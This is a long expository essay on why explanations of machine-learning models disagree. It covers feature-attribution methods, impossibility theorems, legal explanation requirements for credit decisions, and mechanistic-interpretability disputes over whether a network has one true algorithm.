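Some apparent disagreement is only noise. KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so running either one twice on the same input gives slightly different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether grouping numerical data into bands changed the importance each method gave to a person's age by more than a rerun would. On the same 120 cases, the change exceeded the noise in all six conditions for KernelSHAP but in only two of the six for LIME. Without the reruns, readers could easily have mistaken the LIME changes in the other four conditions for real effects.

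Explanations can also differ when researchers keep the method fixed and change the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, to models with equivalent predictions and found that their attributions differed. This can happen because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, just as Maria got her loan from both banks. The attributions conflict only for people who want them to explain the world rather than the model. *Position* (2026) argues that people should want this, since the target of explainable AI is "reality itself".

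*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one relies on people's salaries and the other on their tax bills, which contain almost the same information. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when we switch models. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that leaves out the comparison between salaries and tax bills will be incomplete.

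### What we can't learn from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about single models that applies to every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference examples. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

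The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. The reference applicant earns €20,000 and scores 0.2, and Tom earns €50,000 and scores 0.6. Any complete method must give Tom's income an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, whether the score rises steadily with income or reaches 0.8 at €40,000 and then falls. But a pay rise would improve Tom's score in the first case and lower it in the second.

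The theorem shows that this can happen for any behaviour near the input that we might want to detect. Suppose we use attributions to decide whether a model's score rises or falls as income increases near Tom's level. If the attribution method is complete and linear, our lowest accuracy on any model whose score rises and our lowest accuracy on any model whose score falls add up to at most 1, which we could get by tossing a coin.

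This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the input can be varied around its actual value and some of the reference examples lie outside the range we are asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the usual methods give the right answer.

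The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether they could use attributions to work out which way to change a feature or whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

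They recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, we might want to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model's diagnosis from an X-ray. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one question, but they directly test what we wanted to know.

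All complete methods agree about Tom's income, but we can't use any of them to determine whether a pay rise would help him. The theorem seems to show this, rather than that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey conclude.

### Means and medians

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that we should treat an explanation of this kind as a statistic. An attribution summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, just as an average summarises a set of data. If four households earn €20,000 each and a fifth earns €120,000, their mean income is €40,000 and their median income is €20,000. Neither is the single correct summary, so it would make no sense to test the mean against the median on a set of cases, and we only have to know what each one measures.

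For Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an *interpretation* if it makes an intuitive idea precise and we can see clearly how it does so. Counterfactual explanations have one, because they specify what would need to change to get a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues think that most feature attributions don't. They compare feature importance with computability. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several definitions of computability that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think that they had captured the idea. The proposed definitions of importance are not equivalent, so they can't all have captured the same idea.

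This may be too harsh on Shapley values, since the 0.5 for Maria's salary has a definite meaning. Bordt and colleagues themselves also mention another way to defend a definition, which is to list the properties that any good definition must have and prove that only one definition has them. Shapley gave a proof of this kind. But his list includes completeness and a form of linearity, and the example of Tom's income shows that we can use a method with both and still not learn what we wanted to know. The proof is useful only to someone who already has a reason to want shares that add up to the total.

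People who ignore the question of interpretation can make serious mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on survival. But a rule can have a value near zero even if it has large effects in different circumstances, because those effects can cancel out in the average.

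### When methods agree

Agreement between methods can be a reason to trust an explanation, but it isn't enough. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result is more credible if we can reach it in several ways that have different weaknesses. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They require different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same prediction. But first, each method by itself must give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones. Otherwise the methods might agree only because each gives much the same explanation in every case.

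Because we usually have no independent record of the right explanation to check against, Schuster and Boge regard agreement as necessary for trust, though not as a guarantee of correctness. Maria's loan is a counterexample to this requirement. The Shapley values and the zeros are both correct attributions for a single decision, but they would fail it because they differ. Schuster and Boge could reply that the two methods have different goals. That seems right, but it means that we have to know what each method measures before we can tell whether their disagreement matters.

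Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence that they are correct when they answer different questions. If two people count the guests at a party and both get 40, we have good reason to believe that there are 40 guests. If one of them counted coats instead, the match is weaker evidence, because we would need to know that each guest brought one coat. Two methods that answer different questions may agree because the model is simple. For a score that adds 2 points for a good salary and 3 for a guarantor, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, and removing one input at a time also gives 2 and 3. This agreement is a sign that the inputs don't interact much, but two methods can also both be correct when their figures differ, as they were at Maria's bank.

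This suggests a more modest use for comparisons between methods. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for displaying several explanations side by side, treats agreement as "a practical indicator of explanation robustness" and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more closely, for example because features interact or data are scarce. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly searches for regions of the data in which explanations agree. We can use comparisons in both ways without assuming that one method must be wrong when two differ.

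*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains models so that explanation methods will agree about them. If this training makes the model simpler, the agreement may be genuine. But agreement that a model was trained to produce is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Randomising the weights

Some methods fail whatever question they are meant to answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. They compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks of the same design but with random weights. Schuster and Boge report that most of the methods produced strikingly similar maps for both. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both can't show what the trained network learned. It may mostly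 show the edges of objects in the image, which would explain why it looks so plausible.

This is a good reason to drop a method, at least for explaining what a network has learned, but it doesn't help us choose between the methods that pass. All three explanations of Maria's loan depend on the bank's rule and would generally change if we replaced the rule with a random one.

Researchers have proposed many tests of *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. These tests can disagree, so they don't always show which method is best. In one test, we keep only the inputs that an explanation names and check whether the prediction stays the same. In another, we remove those inputs and check whether the prediction changes. Suppose we explain Maria's loan by her salary alone. At the first bank, this explanation passes the first test because her salary is enough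 by itself, but fails the second because her guarantor would be enough without it. At the second bank, where she needs both, it fails the first test and passes the second.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the tests all treat an explanation as faithful if it is true of the model. But a list of important inputs is ambiguous. It could mean that these inputs were sufficient for the prediction, or that the prediction depended on them, and each meaning requires a different test.

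### What a lender must explain

The law sometimes determines what an explanation must state. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". These reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed listing the factors with the largest Shapley values.

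Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this seems to mislead the applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Splitting the 4 points equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons will list the late payments and the recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

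We could rank factors by what happens when we correct one at a time, but this fails if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero, like Maria's salary and guarantor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They think one purpose of these notices is to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes, and that anyone who uses Shapley values has to show how the values serve that purpose.

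The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to specifying what kind of explanation European law requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held that this did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score. An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the firm should disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, along with a list of other scores so that she could check what it told her.

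According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only an algorithm would not be enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the court said the same about a complex formula and a detailed description of every step. If the firm thinks some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or a court, which will decide how much of it CK may see.

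The court's objection to a formula resembles one of Lewis's complaints about bad explanations, that the information can be true but too jumbled to follow. The court did not hold that a formula would be an incorrect explanation, and on Hempel's account it could explain CK's score very well, since the score follows from the formula and her data. The court requires an explanation to be both true and understandable to the person affected, so a simple story about a procedure the firm never used would also fail.

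Its suggestion about different data would also supply what "equal weighting" left out. Suppose both of Maria's banks refuse Paul, who has neither a good salary nor a guarantor. Each bank could truthfully tell him that it gives the two conditions equal weight. But he needs only one of them at the first bank and both at the second, and he can learn this only if the banks tell him what would have changed the result. Even then, the first bank could choose to tell him only that he would have got the loan with a guarantor. That would be true, but he might not realise that a better salary would also have been enough.

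## Does a trained neural network contain one true explanation of its behaviour?

Maria's loan has several correct explanations partly because each method answers a different question about how the bank's model responds to different inputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that a small network adds numbers by combining angles. This approach seems to leave less room for disagreement, because a trained network gets from input to output in some particular way, and whether an explanation is correct should depend only on whether it describes that way.

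### The ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view of this sort. They start from the fact that many networks generalise. A table of a pendulum's position at every moment for an hour would be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions give the same information in a line or two, because the motion is regular. A network that does well on new data must have learned some regularity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does so by developing internal structure that we can look for. They call the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*, from the German prefix meaning "original".

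An ur-explanation consists of computations over *representations*, which are patterns of activation that stand for something, such as the wheels of a car in a photograph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for representations from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern represents wheels if it occurs when there are wheels in the picture, if removing it makes the network do worse at its task, and if inserting it when there are no wheels makes the network more likely to respond as though there were.

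They then distinguish two sorts of faithfulness. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050. As an explanation of the second program, the first is *behaviourally faithful* because the outputs match, but not *explanatorily faithful*, because the steps differ. An explanation of a network is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations on those inputs.

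Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It must be about the network itself, and not about a larger system built around it. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before it answers doesn't meet this condition.
- It must cite real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
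- It must follow the causes step by step without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" fails, but an explanation by the stronger vibration of the rod's atoms passes.
- It must be falsifiable.

These conditions define a field of research, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think explanations outside it are worthless. They say Varma and colleagues' account of grokking fails the second condition because it relies on a hypothetical measure of efficiency. Yet that account led to new predictions that were correct. So someone can accept the four conditions as a description of one kind of explanation of neural networks and also accept other kinds.

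Even within that kind, explanatory faithfulness alone doesn't pick out a single explanation. The complete record of a network's weights and activations is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it matches the network perfectly at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and say that it is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The account of the angles is far shorter but matches the network less closely. If the ur-explanation is the best compromise between faithfulness and brevity, we need to know how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter explanation, and the definition doesn't specify this.

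### The argument from success

To defend the view that there is an ur-explanation and that researchers could tell when they had found it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument for scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they describe exist. Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Satellite navigation, for example, relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be an astonishing coincidence if relativity were nowhere near the truth.

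They first apply this argument to neural networks, which take the place of scientific theories. Networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be miraculous if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Then they apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. It would be miraculous for an explanation to correctly predict the activations at every layer, and the effects of changing the representations it describes, if it were nothing like the ur-explanation.

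The first application is weaker. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Such a classifier could do very well on ordinary photographs without any miracle, because cows are usually photographed on grass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. The second application is more convincing because researchers can check the explanation at each layer and intervene on the network, whereas the cow classifier's success concerns only its outputs.

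Neither application shows that a network has only one ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi promise to argue for uniqueness in the appendix that contains the argument from success, but they only assert it there. The argument from success couldn't establish it anyway. We can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature or from the motions of its molecules, and both predictions succeed because both descriptions are true. Only the complete record is obviously unique, and it isn't the explanation anyone was looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) grants that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but points out that a realist who wants to recover it also needs evidence that singles it out.

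### One target and many versions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims. Even methods that seem to read an explanation directly from the network rely on assumptions. A *sparse autoencoder*, for instance, is a second network trained to rewrite each pattern of activations as a combination of a few items, called *features*, from a long list. Researchers who use one assume that only a few features are active at a time and that the network combines them by addition.

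The level of precision matters too. A rough account may be enough to steer a network away from bad outputs, but not to guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and they add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Suppose one account predicts a network's activations perfectly on 99 inputs and is off by 10 on the hundredth, while another is off by 1 on all 100. The first is more faithful if we care about the average error (0.1 versus 1), but the second is more faithful if we care about the worst error (10 versus 1).

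This is pluralism about explanations, since many accounts can describe the same network correctly, but not about standards. A tourist and a plumber need different maps of a city, but a map that puts the river on the wrong side of the cathedral is wrong for both. Similarly, people who prefer different accounts of a network can agree about the size of every error in each. They may still disagree about how much error makes an account wrong, and that question may have no correct answer. But this sort of vagueness is common in the rest of science, where few explanations are exactly true.

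### Is there one right way to divide up a network?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that every network has a single true decomposition into parts. They object when other researchers write about finding "ground truth" features or carving networks at their joints. One of their examples is *feature splitting*, which happens when a sparse autoencoder is given more features and tends to find finer ones, so a single feature for dogs might become separate features for terriers and spaniels. Nobody has a principled way to decide which set of features is right. Researchers often treat this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues point out that it is a problem only if exactly one set is right.

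Williams and colleagues compare neural networks with living things. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and no single level contains all the real mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in an explanation of how an animal sees, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. They conclude that we should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, rather than by how well it matches a unique real structure.

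This seems right about dogs and terriers, which conflict no more than red and scarlet did in the pigeon example. But Williams and colleagues give up less than it might appear, because a decomposition helps us to intervene only if changing one of its parts has the effect it leads us to expect. Whether it does is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. So two useful decompositions can both be correct, unless they predict different results from the same intervention.

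### Three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information. Nanda and colleagues' network is a good illustration:

- At the *computational* level, we say what the machine computes and why that is appropriate. This network adds numbers modulo 113.
- At the *algorithmic* level, we say how it represents its inputs and what steps it goes through. It represents numbers as angles and combines them.
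- At the *implementation* level, we say how physical parts carry out those steps. A chip multiplies and adds the weights and activations.

All three accounts are true, and none makes the others redundant. Running the network on a different chip would change only the third. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would fit the first account but not the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level, so they can accept many true explanations of a network at different levels and still hold that its algorithm has one true account.

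The levels are often harder to separate in a large network than in chemistry. Nguyen points out that we frequently can't tell whether to attribute a network's behaviour to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process, the data or some combination of these. A chemist usually has a much better idea of which questions are about molecules and which are about electrons.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), want to know how a network works as a whole. They complain that research on explaining AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a different method for each audience and purpose. Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label would show that it influenced the classification,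 but not why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's insides found neurons that respond both to images and to written words. This finding lets us predict that other labels will fool CLIP too.

To reach this sort of understanding, Kästner and Crook recommend methods from biology. Researchers break an ability down into simpler ones, work out which part of the network is responsible for each, and put the parts back together to see how they interact. This mostly explains the network at Marr's algorithmic level. Kästner and Crook also think that a network is opaque only relative to someone's knowledge and interests, because what we need to know about it depends on what we want to do. But the patterns we need to know about still really underlie the network's behaviour. For example, CLIP has the same neurons whoever uses it, though they matter to an airport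 that wants to scan bags for weapons and perhaps not to someone sorting holiday photographs.

### A dispute about shuffling cards

Explanations at different levels can easily coexist. A harder case arose when two groups of researchers looked for the algorithm in the same sort of network and came up with different ones.

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Any two shuffles done in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, every shuffle can be undone, and one shuffle leaves every card in place. These properties make the shuffles a mathematical *group*, and combining two of them is called multiplying. Addition modulo 113 forms another group. The researchers trained small networks to take any two shuffles and name the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs.

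In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every member of a group in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the members. This is called a *representation* of the group, which is a different use of the word from Harding's. On their account, a network that has to multiply a and b

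1. looks up the matrices for a and b,
2. multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle ab, and
3. gives each possible answer c a score, by multiplying that matrix by the matrix for the reverse of c and adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the result.

With the simplest matrices for shuffles, the sum in the last step is the number of cards that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, reversing it undoes ab exactly and the score is 5. A wrong answer scores at most 3, because a shuffle that moves any card must move at least two. The networks mostly use a slightly smaller set of matrices, which lowers every score by 1. The method of combining angles is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

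The evidence for this account looked strong. In the main network the researchers studied, such scores from two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. When they kept only this part of the outputs, the network's error on new pairs fell by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks do something else. They found that most neurons track *cosets*. One coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5. A neuron can detect whether two shuffles together move the card this way by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. The first shuffle contributes the number assigned to the place where it moves the card from place 1. The second contributes minus the number assigned to the place from which it moves a card to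 place 5.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 2, which contributes 2. If the second shuffle then moves the card in place 2 to place 5, it contributes −2, and the total is zero. If it moves the card in place 4 to place 5 instead, it contributes 2, the total is 4, and the neuron becomes active. An active neuron therefore means that the card has not ended up in place 5. The neuron is also inactive in some cases where the card ends up elsewhere, because it replaces negative totals with zero, but another neuron with the signs reversed can be active in those cases. Knowing whether a card made each of the 25 possible moves from a starting place to a final place is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

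This account led to the surprising prediction that the network should do better under a rule it was never trained with. If the neurons turned negative totals into positive ones instead of zeros, each would catch every case by itself. With this change, the average error over 128 networks fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Also as predicted, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing the sign for both shuffles made no difference.

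Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own account equally well. The number of cosets of this kind that contain both the right answer and a candidate answer equals the number of cards that the two shuffles send to the same place, which is also the sum of the matrix's diagonal. The outputs would therefore look the same whichever method the network used. Apart from a simple case that distinguishes two classes of shuffle, the researchers found no sign that the networks look up or multiply matrices. They concluded that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data".

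### What both accounts had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that Chughtai's and Stander's groups had both described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. (Jaburi is one of the two authors who defend ur-explanations.) Chughtai's group had not explained how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander's group had left many of the weights unexplained, and a network with poorly chosen weights could fit their description and still give wrong answers.

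The earlier accounts were missing a set of points that the matrices rearrange. For five cards, these are typically five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron uses the points' positions along a single direction, which gives numbers like 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. These numbers depend on the matrices, as the first account suggested. They are also the same for all shuffles that send a given point to the same place, which is why the neurons track cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

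They also found that there is one neuron for each pair of points, and that all the neurons use the same direction. When a neuron detects that a card has not ended up in a certain place, it lowers the score of every shuffle that would have put the card there, relative to the others. The correct shuffle's score is never lowered in this way, so it ends up the highest.

This explained the puzzling earlier finding that the networks learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five points for the first representation and ten for the second, so the first needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons for a complete set and the second needs 10 × 10 = 100.

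Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by trying to prove from each that a network would get at least a certain share of the 14,400 answers right, without running it on every pair. For the 100 networks they trained, the coset account never gave a guarantee above zero, while their own account guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, and 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks in which they found no departure from that account. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true and got similar results, so the success of those interventions was weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

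Wu and colleagues admit that a guarantee of zero doesn't refute an account, since they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the account into a proof. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, some pairs of points were missing or the neurons didn't all use the same direction, but both earlier descriptions of individual neurons still held.

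The researchers in this dispute assumed that at least one account was wrong or incomplete, and they made progress by looking for the facts that would show which. None of them suggested that the networks multiply matrices by one standard of explanation and compare cosets by another. Much of each account survived. Each neuron compares one number from the first shuffle with one from the second, which is closer to what Stander and colleagues described than to multiplying whole matrices. One could still describe the network as a whole as multiplying matrices, since it gives the answers it would give if it did. That would describe its results rather than its steps, so it would no longer be a rival account of the algorithm.

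### One network or all of them

Later work supports part of the first account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar network whose neurons square their totals, trained on every possible pair. It proves that, from a random start, training almost certainly leads each neuron to rely on a single basic representation (along with its mirror image, if the representation uses complex numbers). However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the representations a trained network uses depend on its random initial weights. So even if each network has one true algorithm, there may be no single detailed account that is true of every network that does the same task.

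Whether two networks use the same algorithm can also depend on how abstractly we describe it. Researchers had distinguished two types of network for modular addition, "clocks" and "pizzas". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders after several divisions, although they differ in their low-level details. The two types therefore work in the same way under the abstract description and differently under a more detailed one, which makes it harder to say what *the* algorithm of a network is. If we insisted on the most detailed description, we would be back to the complete record.

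Large language models raise a different problem, because many mechanisms work in parallel inside them and several combinations of these mechanisms may each be enough to produce the same output. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare these models to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others go by a witness's manner, but the jury has to return one verdict, and it might have reached the same verdict without some of its members.

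A single explanation could still be true of such a model, but it would have to include all the mechanisms that contributed and how they interacted. Researchers who found one mechanism that could produce the output by itself might easily mistake it for the whole explanation. They might also remove a mechanism, see that the output stayed the same, and wrongly conclude that the mechanism had done nothing.

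## How many explanations of one network pass the same test?

The two rival accounts of the card-shuffling networks fitted much of the same evidence, and other accounts that nobody thought of might have fitted it too. In a very small network, we can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to see whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation.

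Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics. A question is *identifiable*, given certain evidence, if exactly one answer passes the test. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the question of what they are isn't identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations often coexist because they have different aims or give different amounts of detail. The researchers therefore keep the behaviour, the aim and the test fixed, so that differences in these can't account for any variety they find.

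### Two ways to find an algorithm

Researchers can start from the network and look for a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network when they remove everything else. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. They then interpret the circuit by saying what each unit computes. The interpretation has to be consistent. For example, if they interpret two units as holding the values P and Q, and a third as holding "P and Q", then combining the values they read from the first two must always give the value they read from the third.

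Alternatively, researchers can start from an algorithm and search for the units that hold its intermediate values. They test each proposed location by swapping activations between inputs. Take a network that computes *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. We run the network on the inputs 0 and 1 and record the activations of the units that supposedly hold "at least one". Then we run it on 0 and 0, but overwrite those units with the recorded activations. In the algorithm, changing "at least one" from false to true would change the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change the same way. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

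### Counting explanations of exclusive-or

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 perfect circuits by starting from the network. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also tried starting from algorithms. They tested only two, but both passed with perfect accuracy, and they found 159 ways to locate them in the network.

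When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one location for exactly one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true totals for circuits are higher, because in this experiment the researchers only tested circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

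Networks with three units in each hidden layer had fewer explanations for each logical function when they learned several functions at once. The number fell until there were four functions and then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that learns more functions has less spare capacity. Training a network for longer made little difference. They found several explanations even in networks with random weights that happened to compute the right function.

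They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. It was too big for a complete search, so they searched only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits if its earlier layers contain at least one.

### Duplicates and real rivals

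These startling numbers overstate how many rival explanations there are. For another of their exclusive-or networks, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit, two of which differ only in how they describe the output unit. In both, one unit is on when the inputs match, and a second is on unless both inputs are 1. In one interpretation, the output is 1 whenever the first unit is off. In the other, the second unit must also be on. The two interpretations give different results only if both units are off, which never happens on its own because inputs that don't match can't both be 1. A researcher could settle the matter by forcing both units off and looking at the output.

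Other differences are only verbal. In the same network, one successful algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether both or neither are 1, then negates the result. The two are logically equivalent, and the researchers located them in the same units. A unit that represents "not both" in the first algorithm represents "both" in the second, with on and off reversed. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such relabellings, but their list counts these two algorithms separately.

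Merging the duplicates would still leave more than one explanation. For example, "at least one" could be located in either of two units. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or locations. Two explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true, because a network may compute the same thing in two places.

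### A test that random networks can pass

In language models, a value is usually spread over many units, so researchers search for an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the values in an algorithm. Most use linear maps, which only take weighted sums of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, so the interchange test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof requires a few technical conditions, including that every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.

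Their experiments also included networks that can't perform the task. In this task, called *indirect object identification*, a model should continue a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses one. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm with language models whose weights were random, with an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent.

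A map this flexible can perform the computation that the network is supposed to perform, just as a codebreaker who may invent a new codebook for every message can decode any string of letters as a line of Shakespeare. Linear maps gave better evidence. In a model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and some networks seem to store information in ways that such maps miss. Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, it did badly.

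### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for circuits that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the same task of choosing the right name. Their search method penalised a new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. It found two circuits that each got every sentence right with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96.

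Another measurement is evidence that the two circuits are not independent mechanisms, although they appear to be. If each were a true back-up for the other, it would keep working when the other was removed. But removing either circuit cut the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though all but 96 of the other circuit's connections remained in place.

Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that got 86.7 per cent of the sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model broke the chain but left accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. So testing one connection at a time would have missed all three, as with Maria's salary and guarantor.
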